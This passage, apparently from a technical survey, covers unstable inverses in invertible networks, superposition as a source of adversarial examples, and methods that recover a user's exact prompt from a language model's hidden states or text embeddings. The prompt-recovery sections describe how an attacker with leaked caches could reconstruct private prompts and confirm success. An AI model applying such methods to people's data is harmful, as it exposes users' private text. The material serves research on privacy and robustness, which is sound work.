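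When alterations of up to 0.3 changed people's answers, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did. These percentages come from a small number of images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern across several defences. Even training against changes below 0.1 made networks more likely to miss a real change.

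A network can ignore such changes and still be accurate on ordinary digits because, they argue, the data set is unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in these images and stays reliable under large attacks, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Such features are the opposite of the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Training on shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

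This finding is compatible with the earlier evidence that inverting a robust network's representations gives recognisable images. Tramèr's team looked only at the final label, and two images can share a label while their representations are far apart.

### When the inverse explodes

The inverse of an affine coupling layer divides by the scaling factor, so a small factor makes the inverse unstable. Suppose g is the exponential and s outputs −20 for some input. The layer then multiplies x_B by exp(−20), or about 2.1×10⁻⁹, and its inverse multiplies by about 4.9×10⁸. Computers commonly store values near 1 with a rounding error of up to about 6×10⁻⁸. The inverse turns an error of that size into an error of about 29, while pixel values run from 0 to 1.

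Rounding can even give different inputs the same output. If t(x_A) is 1, then the values 0.2 and 0.7 for x_B give outputs that differ by only 10⁻⁹. The computer stores both outputs as exactly 1, so the computation isn't injective even though the formula is, and no inverse can recover the original value. Ten layers that each scale by exp(−2), or about 0.14, have the same effect as one extreme layer.

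In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues proved that an additive layer and its inverse both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of t. An affine layer has no such limit that holds for all inputs. They then used each of two flows that others had trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and a Residual Flow (a flow made of invertible residual blocks), to encode and reconstruct various images. The second and fourth columns show how often the reconstruction error was infinite, and the others show the average error for the remaining images.

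| Images | Glow, infinite | Glow, error | Residual Flow, infinite | Residual Flow, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0% | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.000055 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0% | 0.017 |

Glow was far more precise than the Residual Flow on images like those it had trained on, but it broke down on many others, while the Residual Flow never broke down.

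The inverse can also fail within the training data. One data set of faces used only 32 brightness levels, and training filled the gaps between levels with random noise, so any picture within half a level of a training face counted as training data. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues searched this range for the picture with the largest reconstruction error, which is an adversarial attack on the inverse instead of the label. For two affine networks, the attack found pictures that looked unchanged but that the inverse could not reconstruct at all. For a Residual Flow, it caused only moderate errors, which disappeared when the inverse ran for more steps. The comparison somewhat favours the Residual Flow, because the attack could follow gradients through only five steps of its inverse.

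A classifier can be accurate and still have this problem. One with affine layers classified 89.07% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but its smallest singular value was 1.9×10⁻¹², so its inverse magnified some changes about 500 billion times, and the reconstruction error was infinite.

Several remedies helped:

- Limiting the scaling factor to between 0.5 and 1 makes affine layers more stable. It isn't a guarantee, since 30 such layers could still shrink a value a billionfold, and one of the two networks that failed on faces had this limit.
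- Additive layers and residual blocks can have guaranteed limits, if training controls the Lipschitz constant of the functions inside them. The price is less flexibility in what the network can learn.
- A penalty can discourage instability near the training data. It takes a tiny random step from an input, measures how far the output moves, and does the same for the inverse. With this penalty, the classifier's reconstruction error fell to 0.00096 and its accuracy was 89.47%. Applying it at every tenth training step added about 26% to the training time.
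- Adding a little of the training objective of flows has a similar effect, because that objective heavily penalises singular values near zero. Accuracy was 89.71% with a small weight on this term, but a weight 100 times larger reduced it to 83.28%.

### Likelihoods of unfamiliar images

A flow can also calculate how probable it considers an image:

log p(x) = log p_Z(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

The first term is the log density of the image's code under the simple distribution, and the second measures how much the network expands or shrinks volume around the image. A flow does not always give unfamiliar images low likelihoods. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that flows trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

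An exploding inverse does not seem to be the reason, because the Glow model in the table reconstructs house numbers as well as its own training images. (Where the inverse fails, the formula no longer applies, so the likelihood is meaningless.) The 2018 paper shows that the effect would persist in any version of Glow whose second term is the same for every image, whatever its weights. The paper suggests that these models learn low-level statistics instead of what the pictures show.

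A code can also have a high density without being typical. A Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, but as explained earlier, random codes in many dimensions almost never lie near it. An image's code can therefore have a higher density than that of any training photograph, even if the image is unlike all of them.

### Choosing an inverse for a purpose

Invertibility guarantees neither stability nor meaning, so a designer has to secure each separately. How much stability is enough depends on the use. Some researchers use invertible networks to save memory in training, by recomputing activations backwards instead of storing them. This needs an accurate inverse only near the training images. A flow used to assess unfamiliar images needs an inverse that is accurate everywhere. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* uses residual blocks to reconstruct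 an unknown quantity from measurements, where stability matters because the measurements always contain errors.

Other recent work tries to recover images from representations smaller than the images. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network*, consider tasks such as turning a colour photograph grey and later restoring the colours, or hiding several pictures inside one. Earlier methods used an invertible network to split the photograph into the grey picture and a remainder. They discarded the remainder and replaced it with random numbers when running the network backwards, so the restored picture depended partly on chance even though the network was exactly invertible.

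Huang and Huang avoid the random numbers by adding rows to the table of weights that compresses the image, until the table has at least as many independent rows as the image has channels. They build the recovery step from the inverse of this larger table. They report better results than earlier methods in all three tasks they tried: hiding, resizing and removing colour. They describe the result as an approximate inverse. It can't be exact for every image because the representation contains fewer numbers than the image, so the recovery has to rely on regularities in natural photographs, such as grass usually being green.

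## How packing many features into few dimensions creates adversarial examples

An invertible network has at least as many coordinates as its input, but other networks often have to represent more properties than a layer has dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that scores 1,000 categories from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B scores over 128,000 words and word fragments from 4,096 numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that networks do this by having properties share dimensions, and that this sharing makes the networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

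### Features as directions

Researchers who study the inside of networks often model a representation h as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". The number aᵢ measures how strongly the property is present, and the vector vᵢ, which we can take to have length 1, is the feature's direction in latent space. White's smile vector is one such direction. Researchers have found others for languages, places and the state of a board game, and moving a representation along one of them can change the network's output accordingly. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions counterexamples to the claim that every concept has a direction.

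A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The first term is the feature's own strength. The rest is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions. In superposition, a layer represents more than d recoverable features, so some of their directions must overlap.

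A network can recover features packed into the same dimension because most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose a single dimension holds two features with opposite directions, so that h = a₁ − a₂. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 0.8, then h is 0.8. Replacing negative numbers with zero in h and −h gives 0.8 and 0, the correct strengths of the two features. If both features have a strength of 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both, but this happens less often when the features are rarer. Shi and colleagues note that this method recovers two very rare features almost perfectly, while any purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

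### Small overlaps that add up

Two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. A feature present with a strength of 1 therefore adds about 0.1 to the reading of another. A network can remove errors of this size by subtracting 0.1 from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

An attacker can raise the reading of a target feature by changing many other features at once. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. The target's reading rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, although the whole change has a length of only √400 × 0.05 = 1. Raising the target directly by the same length would add only 1. This resembles Goodfellow's explanation of how tiny changes to many pixels add up, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

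Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in toy models, small networks that compress a list of features and then try to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are the features themselves, so researchers can see every direction and every overlap in W. By Shi's account, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, under changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length.

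Gorton and Lewis extended this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data, from every input to one in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, which they measured as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by 20. Each learned direction has a length of about 1, so this is roughly the number of features per dimension. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under Elhage's form of attack.

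The one clear break in this rise came when the features settled into opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example, and vulnerability dropped. Raising one feature in a pair can only push the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which complicates comparisons between these networks. Gorton and Lewis therefore kept the data fixed and used adversarial training, which made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict,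 so the training may have protected them in other ways too.

### The best attack on overlapping classes

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which change to an input exploits the overlaps most efficiently. In their argmax task, the input contains a few numbers for each class, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. The right answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The researchers can recompute this answer after any change, so they can tell an adversarial example from an input whose correct class has changed.

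The network has two linear steps,

h = W_e·x, z = W_d·h,

where the encoder W_e compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the decoder W_d computes a score for each class. Let w_c be the row of W_d that gives the score of class c. A change δ to the input increases the lead of class k over class j by

(w_k − w_j)·(W_e·δ) = δ·[W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)].

Among all changes of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as the vector in square brackets makes this product largest. The best attack is therefore

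δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction in latent space and w_k − w_j. In the trained networks, the encoder's direction for each class nearly matches the decoder's. If the class directions overlap, the best way to turn class j into class k usually also changes the input numbers for other classes.

#### Five classes in a plane

Suppose there are five classes with one input number each, and the latent space is a plane. The class directions are spaced 72° apart, and the network uses the same directions for writing and reading. For an attack that turns class 0 into class 1, the formula gives a change to input i in proportion to

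cos(72°·(i − 1)) − cos(72°·i).

The table applies this to an input that contains only evidence for class 0. It ignores any limits on input values.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative size of the change | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Input when the answer flips | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 4, which are neither the original class nor the target. Class 2 lies next to class 1 in the plane, so raising it moves the representation towards class 1. Class 4 lies on the far side of class 0, so lowering it moves the representation in the same direction. A change of length 0.37 flips the answer, although class 0 still has by far the most evidence.

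With five directions at right angles in a five-dimensional space, the best attack changes only the inputs for classes 0 and 1. The network's answer flips when the attack reaches a length of 0.71. At that point both inputs are 0.5 and the true answer is a tie, so the network makes no mistake before the right answer changes.

Overlap helps the attacker in two ways. It gives class 1 a score of 0.31 before the attack begins, which reduces class 0's lead from 1 to 0.69. It also lets the attack reduce that lead by 1.86 per unit of length instead of 1.41. The attack therefore needs a length of 0.69 / 1.86 = 0.37.

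The same network also gives some different inputs the same representation. For example, an input with 1 for classes 1 and 4 and 0 elsewhere has the same representation as an input with 0.62 for class 0 alone. The network outputs "class 0" for both, although the first input contains no evidence for class 0. Superposition can therefore break shared meaning as well as input stability. If classes 1 and 4 rarely occur together, this mistake will barely affect the network's ordinary accuracy.

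### Testing the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues attacked trained networks with projected gradient descent and compared the changes it found with those given by the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the gradient of one class's lead over another is exactly the direction that the formula gives. A gradient attack should therefore follow that direction whether or not the classes overlap. The experiments that varied the overlap give better evidence of its effect. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers forced one class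 to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives the accuracy under attacks with a length of up to 0.2.

| Size of the latent space | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
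| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes make the task harder in any number of dimensions, but that can't explain the whole decline. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

### Why attacks transfer

Rotating all the directions in a latent space together leaves the overlaps between them unchanged. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, even if their individual activations look different. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the training data can lead separate networks to the same arrangement of directions.

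They used three kinds of data. When all the input numbers varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were linked in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. In the third kind, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. This left the networks little freedom in how to arrange the classes, and 98% of attacks transferred. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' tables of overlaps was 0.18 with the first kind of data, 0.47 with the second and 0.92 with the third.

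Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same useful patterns from the data. Shared geometry could also explain transfer, because networks with similar geometry can have the same weakness even if the changes to the input contain no evidence for the new answer. Both explanations may be right, since both trace transfer to the training data.

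### Attacks on image classifiers

A photograph doesn't come with a list of its features, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer of image classifiers, where each category has a known direction. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the ten category scores. For each successful attack they computed two lists with one entry per category. One measures how far the change in the pixels pushes towards category c:

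a_c = (gradient of the score z_c with respect to the image)·δ.

The other uses only the weights of the last layer, for an attack from category s to category t:

r_c = w_c·(w_t − w_s).

They left out categories s and t, which would match automatically, and computed the correlation between the remaining entries in the two lists. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the change also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The table shows the averages for attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

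| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation shows that overlaps in the last layer affect what an attack does to other categories, but not that they make the attack possible. Categories with similar directions in the last layer tend to have similar gradients, so an attack that pushes towards one will also push towards the other, whatever makes the network vulnerable.

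The accuracies under attack are a problem for the stronger claim. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between categories from 0.61 to 0.12, but the attack overturned about 80% of the network's correct answers with the narrowest bottleneck and 85% with the widest. Over the same range, accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that adversarial vulnerability isn't just due to a general lack of capacity. But nearly removing superposition from the last layer did not protect the network. The attack may exploit superposition in earlier layers, or something else.

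A network can also develop a bottleneck during training. In vision transformers with no inserted bottleneck, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the representation's variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Networks trained from scratch had similar overlaps between categories each time, such as cats being closer to dogs. But networks that started from one already trained on 14 million images reached close to 100% accuracy, and their categories were about equally spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. Shared geometry in the last layer would not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks like these.

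### Sparse autoencoders as a measuring tool

Measuring superposition in the middle of a network requires a list of its features, which nobody has. Researchers estimate one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It turns a representation h into a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b), h′ = W_dec·z.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original latent space, so h′ is a weighted sum of learned directions. In the basic version, training minimises

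‖h − h′‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|).

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises the total activation, so most entries of z are zero for any given input. Other versions instead keep only the largest few entries. If the original network combines a few features at a time from a large set, the learned directions may match those features.

However, they may not match. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that split one feature into several. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

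Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders to copy the activations of a standard ResNet-18 and three robust versions. With the same number of active entries, the copies were more accurate for the more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer features should be easier to copy. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network might also have less varied activations, which would be easier to copy even if its features overlapped just as much.

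They also counted active entries for ordinary and altered images. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. The count might also rise because unfamiliar activations need more entries to describe them, regardless of how the attack works.

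In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) found a similar but small effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. He continued training two copies of the model on the same text, one of them adversarially. The sparse autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained copy. On a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, that copy activated 1,196 of the autoencoder's entries, while the standard copy activated 1,612.

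### When robust networks have more features

Other measurements show the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how evenly a network uses them. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the sparse autoencoder's total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active entries give F = 4. If one entry instead accounts for 97% of the activation and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

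If superposition caused adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce the number of features a network represents. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. When small networks sorted images into two categories, the number of features rose, in some cases doubling. With ten categories it often fell, by up to 60%. The narrowest networks, however, lost features on every task, and the widest gained them even with ten categories. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and deeper layers gained them.

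This is evidence against a simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness. It may still be compatible with the results of Gorton and Lewis, because their ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories, and Bereska and colleagues tended to find a reduction in features when tasks were hard and capacity was limited.

Counting features also doesn't measure how their directions overlap. A network could represent more features but arrange them so that the overlap does less harm, as with the opposite pairs in the toy models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can even be useful when features tend to occur together, because each can help to reconstruct the other. For example, if most pictures of a dog also show a lead, a little interference from "dog" makes the reading of "lead" more accurate on average. An attacker could still exploit the overlap by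 changing one feature without the other.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features a network drops when adversarial training reduces their number. He used toy models with 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, in 20 dimensions. At every level of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard network kept all 100 in the two settings where features were rarest.

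Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. On this view, superposition lets a standard network keep fragile patterns it would otherwise have no room for, so the two explanations of adversarial examples are compatible. But the experiment's setup made the outcome very likely. The attack could change an input by a length of roughly 1, while no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or fake any of them. The network also had to reconstruct its input rather than classify photographs.

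### Other causes of fragility

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. The pair (x₁, 50·x₂) from the earlier table shows how fragility can arise without superposition. It represents two features in two dimensions at right angles, so they don't interfere, yet an invisible change to x₂ moves the representation a long way. This kind of fragility can't arise in the argmax task, because every input number counts equally towards its class.

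Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could also explain the relabelling experiment, if adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. But they acknowledge that they had no way to vary superposition directly in a real network. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but it is still unknown how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

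One possible test is to train a network to keep its features closer to right angles. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that reducing interference in a language model made it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. It does not show whether the same training would make the model harder to attack. A fair comparison would have to keep the number of features the same, because a network can also reduce interference by representing fewer features.

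## Recovering a prompt from a language model's hidden states

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, called the token's hidden state. In the models discussed here, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model uses this state to predict the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it contains 4,096 numbers, however long the prompt is. Image classifiers that compress their input into a few thousand numbers give many dissimilar images nearly the same representation, so a language model might do the same with prompts.

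Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never have exactly the same hidden state at the last token. They also developed an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from its hidden states, without training a decoder or assuming that the prompt is sensible text.

### Why exact collisions are so unlikely

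The theorem can hold even though several parts of a transformer are not injective, because it covers only prompts, not every possible list of numbers. For example, a common normalisation step subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) produce the same output. The blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, named after the paper, notes that the title may look misleading or deliberately provocative for this reason. But a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, and two of them produce the same hidden states only if their activations happen to differ in exactly the way that some step erases.

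A variant of the earlier linear example shows why this is unlikely. Suppose a prompt is a pair of digits, x₁ and x₂, and its representation is the single number x₁ + w·x₂. Two different prompts can have the same representation only if w is a ratio of two whole numbers between −9 and 9, such as 1/2. There are finitely many such ratios, so a w drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. If x₁ and x₂ could be any real numbers, some different prompts would share a representation for every value of w.

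For a real transformer, the proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their last-token states r as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The operations in a standard transformer make h real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

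A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the network can pass on the last token's embedding (its learned vector) and position. If they differ earlier, the network can use its attention mechanism to copy the first differing token to the last position. The weights for which s and s′ collide therefore have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that cause any collision also have measure zero. Training starts from weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so with probability one the initial weights cause no collisions.

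Training could still move the weights into a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with

θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that for η between 0 and 1, this step is locally reversible except on a set of measure zero. It follows that the starting weights from which a step would lead to a collision also have measure zero, and this remains true after any finite number of steps.

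Someone can still create a collision by hand, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary exactly the same embedding. Swapping one word for the other then leaves the model's hidden states unchanged.

### Searching for collisions in trained models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions in any model or layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.

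Activations also grow with depth, so the increase in distance does not mean that later layers separate prompts better. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour in several Llama and Qwen models, focusing on the most crowded 1% of prompts. This distance stayed roughly stable with depth when divided by the average length of the state vectors at each layer.

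Nikolaou also tested models whose weights had been rounded to save memory, and found no collisions. The smallest last-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.274 with unrounded weights, 6.597 with 8-bit weights and 2.281 with 4-bit weights. A separate comparison gave 0.620 for the same unrounded model, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

In a more demanding test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma-3-1B, the two models for which they report results.

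Another test used 10,000 prompts that began with different passages from Wikipedia and all ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", but the smallest distance between any two prompts' last-token states at Llama's last layer was 6.227. The last token's state therefore keeps traces of earlier text that has no effect on the model's next word.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

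Nikolaou's algorithm, SIPIT, needs access to the model and to one layer's hidden state at every position in the prompt. It recovers the tokens from left to right. At each position it already knows the earlier tokens, so it can try candidates for the current one until one reproduces the observed state.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, the secret prompt is "ab", and each hidden state is a single number. The observed states are 0.2 and −0.1. The table shows the state that each candidate would produce.

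| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| c | −0.4 | 0.7 |

At the first position, only "a" gives 0.2. The algorithm then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" gives −0.1 at the second position. This takes at most six tries, three for each position, compared with nine for testing every two-token prompt. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the algorithm needs at most about a million tries to recover a 20-token prompt, out of roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

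To reduce the number of tries further, SIPIT treats the unknown token's embedding as a list of adjustable numbers. It adjusts them by gradient descent to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and tries the tokens with the nearest embeddings first. This affects only the speed, because SIPIT accepts a token only if it reproduces the observed state.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 3,890 seconds per prompt. An earlier gradient-based method, HardPrompts, recovered none, but the comparison is weak because HardPrompts was designed for models that combine images and text and had to be adapted.

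SIPIT can recover prompts that make no sense. In another test on GPT-2, it recovered strings of 100 random tokens in 107 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for passages from Wikipedia. SIPIT checks each token against the model, so it adds no content of its own, unlike an image inversion that relies on a prior.

The theorem also implies that the last token's state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for recovering it from that state. Without the earlier states, a search can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest.

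An attacker could obtain the hidden states at every position from a leaked cache or a service that splits a model across several computers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that stored hidden states should have the same legal protection as prompts. They note that Hamburg's data protection authority was considering models' weights, not the states computed from a user's prompt, when it questioned in 2024 whether language models contain personal data.

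### Searching with continuous vectors

SIPIT tests real tokens throughout its search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies what happens without tests during the search. Its method also adjusts a continuous vector until the vector reproduces the observed state, but only then tests the nearest tokens, in order of distance. If none of them reproduces the state, the method accepts the nearest one anyway.

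They applied this to 10-token prompts from web pages, using the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small at every position. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but increasing only the steps to 2,000 also raised recovery to about 84%.

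SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a shared test set at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the continuous method recovered 96% of them at 30.6 seconds per token.

Most of the continuous method's errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector can be nearer to the wrong one. Names, technical terms and numbers were easier to recover, which matters for privacy because they are often the most sensitive part of a text. But the analysis counts errors, and common tokens would account for many of those even if every token were equally hard to recover.

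An attacker who doesn't know the original prompt can also tell whether the recovery has worked. After choosing a token, the method runs the model on it and measures how far the resulting state is from the observed one. For correctly recovered prompts, the total mismatch was around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, it jumped and kept growing, because every later state depends on that token. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones.

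### Trained inverters for text embeddings

Many search systems store a whole passage as a single vector, called a text embedding. SIPIT can't recover the passage from this vector because there are no separate states to match one by one. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, instead trained a network to guess the text and then repeatedly revise the guess so that its embedding moves closer to the stored one. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) describes a network trained to generate the text directly from the embedding.

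Other trained inverters use a language model's output. One by Morris and colleagues reconstructs a prompt from the probability the model gives each possible next token. Nazir and colleagues (2025) extended this to the probabilities at several successive steps, which let them recover more prompts exactly.

These methods work with much less information than SIPIT, but they need training and do not guarantee an exact result. Like the trained image decoders described earlier, they may fill gaps with whatever was common in their training data. Comparing a guess's embedding with the target embedding can expose a bad guess, but a close match proves the guess is right only if no other text has an equally close embedding.

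### How much error recovery can tolerate

The inverse of an injective function can magnify small errors, as it does for some invertible networks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT recovers the right token if the error in the observed state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates. In the example above, the closest states at the second position are 0.5 and 0.7, so SIPIT tolerates any error below 0.1. An error of 0.15 could change a's state from 0.5 to 0.65, which is closer to c's state of 0.7.

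Von Strauss showed that, for any finite set of prompts, errors smaller than half the smallest distance between any two hidden states cannot make two states collide. A larger error can move the two closest states to the point halfway between them, so this limit is exact.

The injectivity theorem guarantees only that the smallest distance between representations is greater than zero. In the example with pairs of digits, setting w to 0.5001 gives every pair its own representation. But (1, 0) becomes 1 and (0, 2) becomes 1.0002, so an error of 0.0001 is enough to confuse them. At Llama-3.1-8B's first layer, the closest two prompts in Nikolaou's sample were 0.001 apart, so an error must stay below 0.0005 to guarantee that no two prompts in that sample are confused. The full set of possible prompts is far too large to check and may contain much closer pairs.

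Some prompts produce hidden states that are extremely close together. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a sequence's last token is repeated once more, the last-token states of the original and extended sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones that differed in length by one digit were almost too close for the computer's number format to distinguish at about 50 tokens. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

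Barbero and colleagues think this helps explain why language models have trouble counting and copying. When they asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits.

This does not contradict the injectivity theorem, which fixes a maximum length and allows arbitrarily small distances. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance levelled off as prompts got longer, but they measured this on samples of ordinary text, where long runs of a single token are rare.

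### Rounding and very long prompts

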